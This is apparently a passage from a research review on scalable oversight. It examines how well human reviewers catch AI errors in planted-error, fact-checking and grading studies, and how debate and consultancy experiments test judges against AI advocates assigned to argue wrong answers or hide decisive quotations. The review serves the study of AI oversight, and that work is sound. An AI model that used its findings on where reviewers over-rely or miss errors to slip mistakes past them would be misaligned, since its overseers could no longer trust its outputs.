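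However, a reviewer who can find planted errors may not be able to find the AI's own. Planted errors may be cruder than the AI's, or clash with the explanation around them. Planting also changes the base rate of errors. A reviewer who sees an error in every second output has good reason to become suspicious, and may catch a far larger share of errors than they would if one output in 50 were wrong. We can put the measured catch and override rates into the accuracy formula with a realistic value of a, but this works only if reviewers would behave the same way at that error rate. Once reviewers learn that researchers plant errors, they may also start looking for signs of planting.

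Dong and colleagues first had 12 experts with teaching experience score 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, on at most three qualities per video. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that its scores had been changed. The researchers later dropped 8 of the 34 planted errors, leaving 26 that an expert could verify from the video alone.

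| Planted errors | Flagged |
|---|---|
| All 26 | 44% |
| AI score too high | 51% |
| AI score too low | 40% |
| Wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| Wrong by 3 points | 41% |
| Wrong by 4 points | 55% |

The experts missed 45% of the four-point errors, the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 5, and flagged 10% of the correct scores. Across all levels of agreement, they agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

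The screening probably made the planted errors easier to find than many real ones. One video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI spotted the mistake, but all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Planted errors had to be verifiable from the video, which excludes errors like this one, although they are a central concern of scalable oversight. The AI had also made six larger errors of its own, but the researchers left these out of the detection analysis, so we can't compare how well the experts caught real and planted errors.

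Flagging an error rarely led the experts to change their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But these experts had already given their own scores, and those who thought the AI was wrong had no reason to revise a score they still believed, so keeping it was often right. In a workplace where the AI's score stands unless the reviewer changes it, the same inaction would leave the error in place. The 44% is therefore a detection rate and doesn't measure how many final scores were right.

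The study also used only 26 planted errors and 12 experts. Together these produced 312 judgments, more than the 290 in the power calculation, but the number of different errors and experts matters more than the total.

### Less effort or poor weighing of the AI's advice?

A judge may miss an AI error because they stopped looking, or because they found evidence against the AI's answer but gave that evidence too little weight. They may also give their own evidence too much weight and overrule a correct answer. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is unusual in measuring people's effort separately from how they weigh the AI's advice.

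Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave only a probability that each statement was true, with no arguments. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, and following the AI would have given 73.3%. These averages are close, but there were large differences between statements. The table compares the accuracy of following the AI with people's estimated accuracy at three levels of the AI's confidence.

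| AI's probability that the statement is true | Following the AI | People who saw the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was fairly confident. The researchers used these results to design five policies and tested them on new participants. Each person judged 40 statements, eight under each policy. Two of the policies used confidence-based routing, in which people judged only the statements the AI was unsure about.

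| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI probability for the statement | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three rough AI probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI probability for the statement | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points, so people added something. But nearly all the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

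The AI's advice made people work less. When people judged every statement, showing them the AI's probability cut the average time from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements on which they reported using outside sources from 69% to 63%. The drop in time was largest when the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues used statements judged without the AI's probability to estimate how informative people's own research was at each level of effort, and then how informative it would be at the lower level. They estimated that the chance of a person's own research pointing to the right answer fell by only 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI considered probably false.

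Poor weighing of the evidence did more damage. A statistical formula that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's was right 75.3% of the time, while the people themselves were right 73.3% of the time. From this gap, the researchers calculate the smallest share of people's mistakes that must come from combining the evidence badly:

(75.32 − 73.26) ÷ (100 − 73.26) ≈ 7.7%

Most of this came from people's overconfidence in their own research. In the first stage, 29% of the statements people called definitely false were true. In a simple model where the correct weight for independent evidence is 1, people gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8. The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI's evidence would raise it by 0.1.

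The split between effort and weighing depends on strong assumptions. The researchers measured effort by time, clicks on a search link and people's own reports, so they would miss someone who kept the page open but thought less carefully. They also assumed everyone combined the evidence in the same way, and they hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance. The result may not apply to experts. In the same kind of model, the radiologists in Moehring's earlier study gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26.

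Agarwal and colleagues also used the first-stage results to predict how people would do with a better AI, without running a new experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right on 83.0%. The best division of work would still give people 13.9% of the statements but raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

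## Which part of the AI's help changes the judgment?

Catch and override rates don't identify which part of the AI's output influenced the judge. A fact-checking assistant may show web pages, quotations, an argument, a verdict and a confidence score on one screen. Someone who just copies the verdict may give the same answer as someone who judges the claim by weighing the quotations.

An ablation can separate the effect of the AI's quotations from the effect of its verdict. Researchers remove or alter one part of the help, keep everything else the same, and see whether people's judgments change. If removing the quotations lowers people's accuracy but removing the verdict doesn't, people were probably using the quotations. As with the catch rate, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

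### Showing the help in stages

One way to run an ablation is to give the same person each part of the AI's help in turn. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* with 27 people and RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles where the solver finds the missing panel of a pattern. People answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

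| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. Adding the explanation only made them more confident, but they always saw it after committing to a judgment twice, so it might have done more if it had come earlier. In a second experiment, separate groups received different kinds of help, and the explanations again added nothing measurable to the AI's answer. However, each group had only 20 people, and different AI models supplied the answers in different groups, so the groups differed in more than the form of the explanation.

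The result was very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
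| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who read the AI's explanation were 12.5 points more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and also caught more of its wrong ones, so the explanation didn't just make them more trusting. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, which is harder with a description of a visual pattern.

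The AI's stated probabilities made little difference to accuracy on the LSAT questions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI teammates, also found that stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant

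Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested many more combinations on a task closer to real oversight. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users and used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the answer key for each sentence. Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of correctly formatted attempts that gave that verdict.

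Although the AI was more accurate overall (87.7% against 75.1% for individual raters), people did better where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5% and the majority vote of unassisted raters scored 71.3%. Confidence-based routing, with people judging only those 280 sentences, therefore raised the total:

87.7% + (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%

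(The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably flatters this result slightly.)

The next experiment tested what kind of help would improve people's judgments on the sentences where the AI was unsure. One group worked without help, and nine groups each saw a different version of the AI's output. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. Eight versions showed different selections from the search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The ninth showed two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

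The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences. The last figure is calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the version with search results and quotations made raters significantly more accurate overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Search results without the selected quotations left accuracy at 68.7%, about the same as no help, so the AI's choice of passages seems to have been the useful part. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but they missed over half of its errors.

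The best version depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose raters would respond in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, a. The two assisted versions would then be equally accurate when

79.3a + 64(1 − a) = 86a + 45(1 − a)

which gives an a of about 74%. Routing had left people with sentences on which the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and there hiding the verdict works better. On easier sentences, showing the verdict could give higher total accuracy while still letting through more of the AI's errors. Jain and colleagues did find that some other versions beat the quotations where the AI was more confident.

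It's less clear which part of the help caused the over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence did significantly worse than unassisted raters. The drop was not significant for people who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict. But the estimated drop for one of these two groups was 0.343 in log-odds, almost the same as the significant drop of 0.356 for people who saw the verdict with confidence. The experiment therefore can't establish that a verdict is harmless on its own.

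Showing people two opposing outputs avoided over-reliance but also removed the benefit of the AI's help. Accuracy was 64.9%, and the researchers suspect that some people ignored the text because there was so much of it.

Raters also spent longer on each sentence with every kind of help, and quotations added more time than several other kinds. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from extra work that the quotations prompted, such as visiting the linked pages. In separate groups that received a bonus for high accuracy, quotations gave no significant advantage (72.4% against 68.9% without help), and raters still relied too heavily on verdicts.

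### How much of the gain was practice?

The ten-group experiment produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran an extra round, open to all previous participants, with the search results and quotations. Routing the 280 sentences to these raters gave a total accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the original unassisted raters.

The two-point gain can't be attributed to the evidence alone, because the assisted ratings also came later, from people who had had more practice. A final wave of experiments shows how much this confound matters.

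| Round | Help with the 280 sentences | Total accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 89.3% |
| Extra | Search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Final | None | 90.3% |
| Final | Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Final | Everything, including verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

By the final wave, unassisted raters had closed half of the two-point gap. Each sentence had 3.61 votes in that wave, down from 5.5 in the first round, and a majority vote is usually less accurate with fewer votes. The total with quotations fell by 0.8 points between the extra round and the final wave, even though the raters had gained experience. If having fewer votes caused that drop and lowered the unassisted raters' score by the same amount, they would otherwise have reached about 91.1%, and practice would account for nearly the whole gap.

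That probably goes too far, because the raters in the extra round had less practice than those in the final wave. The ten-group experiment gives a cleaner estimate, since its groups worked at about the same time. There the quotations raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by 6.0 points, which is worth

6.0 × (280 ÷ 1,918) ≈ 0.9 points

of total accuracy. That calculation uses individual ratings instead of majority votes, so it is only a rough guide. Together, the figures suggest that practice could explain about half of the two-point gap, and possibly much more. The quotations were worth perhaps one point to less experienced raters and almost nothing to practised ones.

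Jain and colleagues say practice may have contributed to the high accuracy in the extra round. "Practice" here may cover more than learning. Some people had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and weaker raters may have been less likely to return.

The human contribution remains after this correction, since unassisted people in the final wave still raised total accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 90.3%. But the value of helping them became doubtful. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, while people who saw the full output with confidence scored significantly worse, at 70.0%. An ablation done with beginners may therefore lead researchers to choose help that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

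### Passages or an explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also compared evidence with explanations. An AI extracted facts, such as a study's location and main finding, from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced about 30% of the AI's answers with plausible false ones, and 162 people judged which answers were correct. One group had the full article, another had three passages retrieved by matching words, and a third had only an AI-written explanation.

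The paper reports accuracy and the share of answers people accepted. Those two figures are enough to estimate the catch rate. Both include the right answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other removes these and leaves only the verdicts on wrong answers:

catch rate = ½ + (accuracy − share accepted) ÷ (2 × share of wrong answers)

The last two columns follow from this calculation.

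| Help | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% | about 2% |

The differences in total accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with the explanation caught only about half as many errors as people with the passages. The explanation group was also the fastest, taking 25 seconds to reach a correct judgment, compared with 46 for people with the article. Someone who saw only accuracy and speed might well have chosen the explanation.

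However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading an explanation. People in that group could not consult the article, so they had the explanation instead of the evidence, not in addition to it. The researchers also told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong instead. People who thought the explanation was an independent check therefore had good reason to trust it too much.

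### Doing research after seeing the AI's answer

People might rely less on the AI if they had more time and could look things up. The second study in *Confirmation bias* gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each, on law, surgery and Lojban. It asked them to read an answer and argument from GPT-4 for each question, then research the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI output.

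| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer and research guidance | 53* | 73% | 6 points |
| AI answer only | 53* | 74% | 4 points |
| No AI help | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

(*Approximate, since the researchers assigned people at random within each wave.)

The guidance didn't improve accuracy. Among the first 67 participants, people with guidance were slightly but significantly less accurate, at 72% against 74%. The remaining 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned $15 for most of the questions they got right, showed no such difference. The guidance was fairly poor, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. The result therefore counts more against this guidance than against guidance in general.

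The comparison with the unassisted group is much less certain. Chance didn't decide who joined it, and with ten people and such varied scores, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between about 64% and 82%. But the spread of the scores is interesting. If everyone were equally able and answered independently, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about

√(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 48) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

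The people who saw the AI's answers varied no more than this, as we would expect if they mostly followed the same source. The unassisted people varied about twice as much. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Another two scored 50.0% and 58.3%. The AI's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, with little effect on the average.

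People also became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. For example, a person may find a source that supports one claim in the AI's argument and take it as support for the conclusion.

Another possible explanation is that easily found sources are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so honest research would lead people to the same mistake. We could test this by checking whether unassisted people moved towards the same wrong answers. Under either explanation, research that began with the AI's answer was a poor way to find its errors.

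### The same score with a different label

The label "AI" may influence people even when nothing else changes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, labeled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The researchers had chosen the score themselves, and it was always wrong.

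The student's work contained five answers, each clearly marked as correct or incorrect, so teachers only had to count and didn't need to find any mistakes. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the score should have been 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the score should have been 2. The table shows how far the teachers' own scores were from the correct score on average.

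| Suggested score | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 |

When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% difference, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by 1.38. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference is 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small.

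For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is very imprecise, and its interval (−0.63 to +0.41) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

The reason for the difference is harder to establish. In separate analyses, the researchers attributed 73% of the effect on harsh scores to the grader's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. Teachers also rated the grader's ability and responsibility after choosing their own score, so they may have been justifying the score they had just given. The researchers interpret the ability result as teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but they also report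 that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* also highlights that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI scores. The finding is more tentative in the paper, because some of the differences between these groups and other teachers could be due to chance.

The label was also a fairly small part of the problem. Even when teachers thought a colleague had chosen the harsh score, their own scores were 1.38 points away from one they could have counted for themselves. The suggested 5 may have pulled their scores towards it, but the experiment can't measure that effect because no group graded the work without a suggestion. Labels may matter less still on other tasks. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues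 (2025) surveyed 1,601 people in an experiment and found that labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

### When one part makes up for another

Removing one part of the AI's help may change how people use the rest. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation, only the verdict and a certainty score.

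People used the AI's wrong verdicts 39%, 32% and 36% of the time respectively, with no significant difference between the groups. However, 83% of the people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of the others. People without an explanation seem to have read more evidence, which may have hidden the effect of removing the explanation.

Removing one part of the AI's help at a time can hide how much the parts matter. Suppose people answer 60% of questions correctly without help, 75% with either evidence or an explanation alone, and 77% with both. Removing either part lowers accuracy by only two points, so two separate ablations would suggest that neither matters much, even though removing both lowers it by 17 points.

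The solution is to test every combination, in what researchers call a factorial design. They can then measure the interaction, which is the difference between what one part adds in the presence of the other and what it adds alone:

interaction = (77 − 75) − (75 − 60) = −13 points

An interaction is negative when parts of the AI's help partly replace each other, and positive when they work better together, as when a long document helps only if the reader also gets an explanation of where to look.

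*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a factorial experiment with 308 people that varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so an explanation's effect depended partly on its content.

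Factorial designs quickly become large. Five parts that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, of which Jain and colleagues tested only a few. Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. In a two-part experiment with people divided equally among the four groups, researchers need about four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect of one part.

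Even a complete factorial experiment can't fully separate the person's judgment from the AI's when the AI chooses the evidence. In the fact-checking study, raters who never saw a verdict still read quotations that the AI had selected. If those quotations all supported the same verdict, raters could reach the AI's conclusion without questioning it. A stronger test than hiding the verdict would be to give some raters genuine quotations selected to support the wrong verdict, and see whether they look for the missing evidence.

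## What do debate and consultancy experiments show about the human judge?

In a debate, half of the arguments the judge sees defend the wrong answer, and the judge can't simply adopt the AI's conclusion because the AI debaters defend different answers. Debate and assigned consultancy are therefore good tests of whether people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, but much poorer tests of whether a person improves on the AI.

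### What the designs control and what they leave open

The cleanest way to rule out prior knowledge is to ask about a text that the judge can't read. Michael and colleagues chose questions from QuALITY, the set of story questions that Bowman's team also used. They kept only questions that most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every annotator got right with unlimited time. In the average debate, the debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story. A judge who sees so little of the story gains no advantage from the know-or-defer rule.

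Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question and measured what people could do without debaters. With only the question and two possible answers in front of them, people were right 60% of the time, probably because some answers sounded more plausible than others. Anyone who assumed a floor of 50% would have credited the debates with ten points that people could get alone. (This baseline used 24 questions and the debates used 47 others, so the comparison is approximate.)

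Assigned consultancy controls for deference, since a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, as does a judge who believes none. A score reliably above 50% therefore means the judge could, to some extent, tell honest consultants from dishonest ones.

Neither design measures what the AI would have answered alone. Researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, so one debater always argues for the correct answer, even if the AI couldn't have picked it out itself. Khan and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo, the OpenAI model that supplied their debaters, by having it read the story and answer directly. It was right 92.5% of the time. People who judged its debates were right 88% of the time, so the marginal human contribution was about −4.5 points.

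A negative figure was almost inevitable because only the AI had access to the story. The experiment simulates a future in which an AI knows more than its judge and may lie about what it knows, and it measures how much of the truth the judge still learns when a debater is dishonest. It could hardly have shown complementarity, since people could add only their judgment of the arguments.

### People judging debates about stories

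In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges. The table shows how often the judges were right, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| Who argues | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

The ten-point difference in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but there is no detectable difference in the second. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Against dishonest human consultants, judges were right only 60% of the time. Judges from the same pool therefore looked far more capable when the consultant was less persuasive, so a judge's accuracy depends partly on who is arguing.

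The conditions also ran at different times. Debates between people began in February 2023. The team added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, by which time the mix of participants had changed.

Some judges did much better than others. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, while everyone else averaged about 79%. Luck probably widened that gap, because these two were singled out after the results were known. Someone whose true accuracy is 84% would get 18 verdicts in a row right about 4% of the time, and there were 19 participants.

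Judges look less successful by the scoring rule than by accuracy. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, and −1.16 to −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, the penalties for extra rounds and misplaced confidence outweighed what judges gained from the arguments.

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

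Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds had the same accuracy in debate as those who only read a finished transcript. Any contribution the judges made therefore came from weighing the arguments rather than from cross-examination.

The researchers also read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts. In 14% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge had deferred to the consultant despite having no plausible evidence. Far more often (74%), the judge had failed to get the decisive quotation out of a consultant who was hiding it. In debates, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations (67%), although judges misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in a quarter of the wrong verdicts.

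In debate, combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-4-Turbo alone. A fair comparison would also combine several answers from the model. With only 47 questions, the 2.5-point gap between 92.5% and 95% is about one question.

### Replacing the person with a model

A swap test replaces the human judge with a weaker model and keeps the arguments the same. If the model does just as well, the experiment shows that the method works with a weak judge, but not that the judge needs to be human. Khan and colleagues used both human and model judges.

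| What the judge sees | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Assigned consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Reading a debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and the model, so people stayed 12 points ahead. The debate removed 70% of people's errors and 54% of the model's, because people made fewer to begin with. Consultancy, in which a single advocate who might be lying argues without an opponent, raised accuracy by 18 points for people and 6 for the model. The human judge was therefore hardest to replace in consultancy.

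Swapping a model in for the human judge is a fair test only if the model is set up well. On a larger set of questions, showing GPT-4-Turbo four worked examples raised its accuracy by about six percentage points, and taking the majority of three verdicts raised it by about four. Either change might have removed a third to a half of the human judges' lead over the model in debate.

Equal scores don't make the person redundant, because the two judges may be right about different things. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right about 70.1% of COVID-19 claims after a debate, and GPT-4o was right about 69.8% after the same debates. They gave the same verdict 67.9% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on

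0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 ≈ 58%

so they shared some mistakes but still disagreed on about a third of the claims. That leaves about 16% of verdicts on which only the person was right, and about as many on which only GPT-4o was. A rule that could tell these apart would have gained a lot from having both.

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks in 2024, using only models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. But on tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and general knowledge, weaker judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered the question themselves. On tasks with a text, judges did best when they could read it. This fits the idea that much of debate's large advantage in the story experiments comes from access to the text.

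The same team also compared debate with open consultancy, reusing their existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. Judges noticed the model's wrong choices much more often in debate, but they were somewhat less accurate when the model was right. On tasks with a text, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, so wrongly rejecting one more percentage point of its correct choices lowers total accuracy about as much as catching seven more points of its wrong choices raises it. Judges had higher total accuracy with open consultancy on those tasks, even though they missed more of the model's errors.

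### How much of a gain could come from random switching?

The largest recent experiment with human judges is by Carro and colleagues, from October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about subjects such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. Roughly half held the false belief. Participants then judged a more specific pair of statements before and after a debate or a consultancy.

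The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate needs care because the group started below 50%. If more people are wrong than right, switching answers at random will correct more verdicts than it spoils. The expected change is

share who switch × (1 − 2 × starting accuracy)

Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 were right at first and 54 were wrong. A quarter of them switched, so random switching would have produced a gain of

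0.25 × (1 − 2 × 0.413) ≈ 4.3 points

The actual gain was 16.3 points. Nineteen of the 23 switches went from wrong to right. If the people who switched had been chosen at random, a result that good would occur about 0.6% of the time.

Dividing the group by general belief makes the evidence weaker and changes where it comes from.

| General belief | Right before | Right after | Gain | Gain expected from random switching |
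|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | +8.5 | −4.0 |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | +24.4 | +20.0 |

Carro and colleagues point out that debate helped people with the false belief most. But random switching would have produced most of that gain, and even after the debate this group was less accurate than a coin toss. People with the true belief gained less, but random switching would have made them less accurate, so their gain is better evidence of judgment. When belief is taken into account in this way, random switching would match the observed result about 3% of the time instead of 0.6%.

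The experiment tests the same thing in two other groups, whose members also read a debate alone and gave a second verdict before they joined a discussion. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Right at first, then switched | Wrong at first, then switched | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
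| Debate, later a discussion among people | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later a discussion with two models | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate groups | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Assigned consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Together, the three debate groups started so close to 50% accuracy that random switching explains less than one point of their gain. Debate seems to have raised accuracy by about ten points rather than sixteen, but that gain is hard to attribute to chance. People who read a debate were more than twice as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one.

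People who questioned a consultant switched answers more often, but they did so about as often when they had been right as when they had been wrong. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The effect may also extend beyond the question debated. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% of them were right. This is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, so it is unclear whether they learned something general.

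### Were the people better judges than the models?

The title of the paper by Carro and colleagues contrasts people, who correct their judgments, with weaker AI models, which do not. The contrast is about gains in accuracy, not final accuracy. Without help, the commercial models already picked the true statement about 85% to 93% of the time, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 85.3% to 78.9% was not significant. All of these models still ended at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the people. On accuracy alone, the models do better in the swap test, mainly because they already knew the facts.

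To give the models more room to improve, the researchers instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, almost the same as the three human groups combined. GPT-4o gained seven points, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned belief and to change its mind if the debate was convincing enough.

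Three small open models did worse, and the order of the arguments strongly affected their judgments. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. The term "weaker AI models" therefore includes some judges that improved about as much as people did and others that could barely judge a debate.

The researchers left out open consultancy and chose not to report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have picked the true statement itself. Given how well the weaker models did, the marginal human contribution was almost certainly well below zero. The experiment shows that people can use a debate to improve their judgment on subjects they know little about.

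### Voting panels and mixed rooms

After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the people who had read a debate into 72 panels of three. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy in the human part of the study. But the panels combined verdicts that individuals had already given, and majority voting added little to the individuals' accuracy of about 61%. Weighted voting was right on only two more panels than a simple majority.

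Live discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

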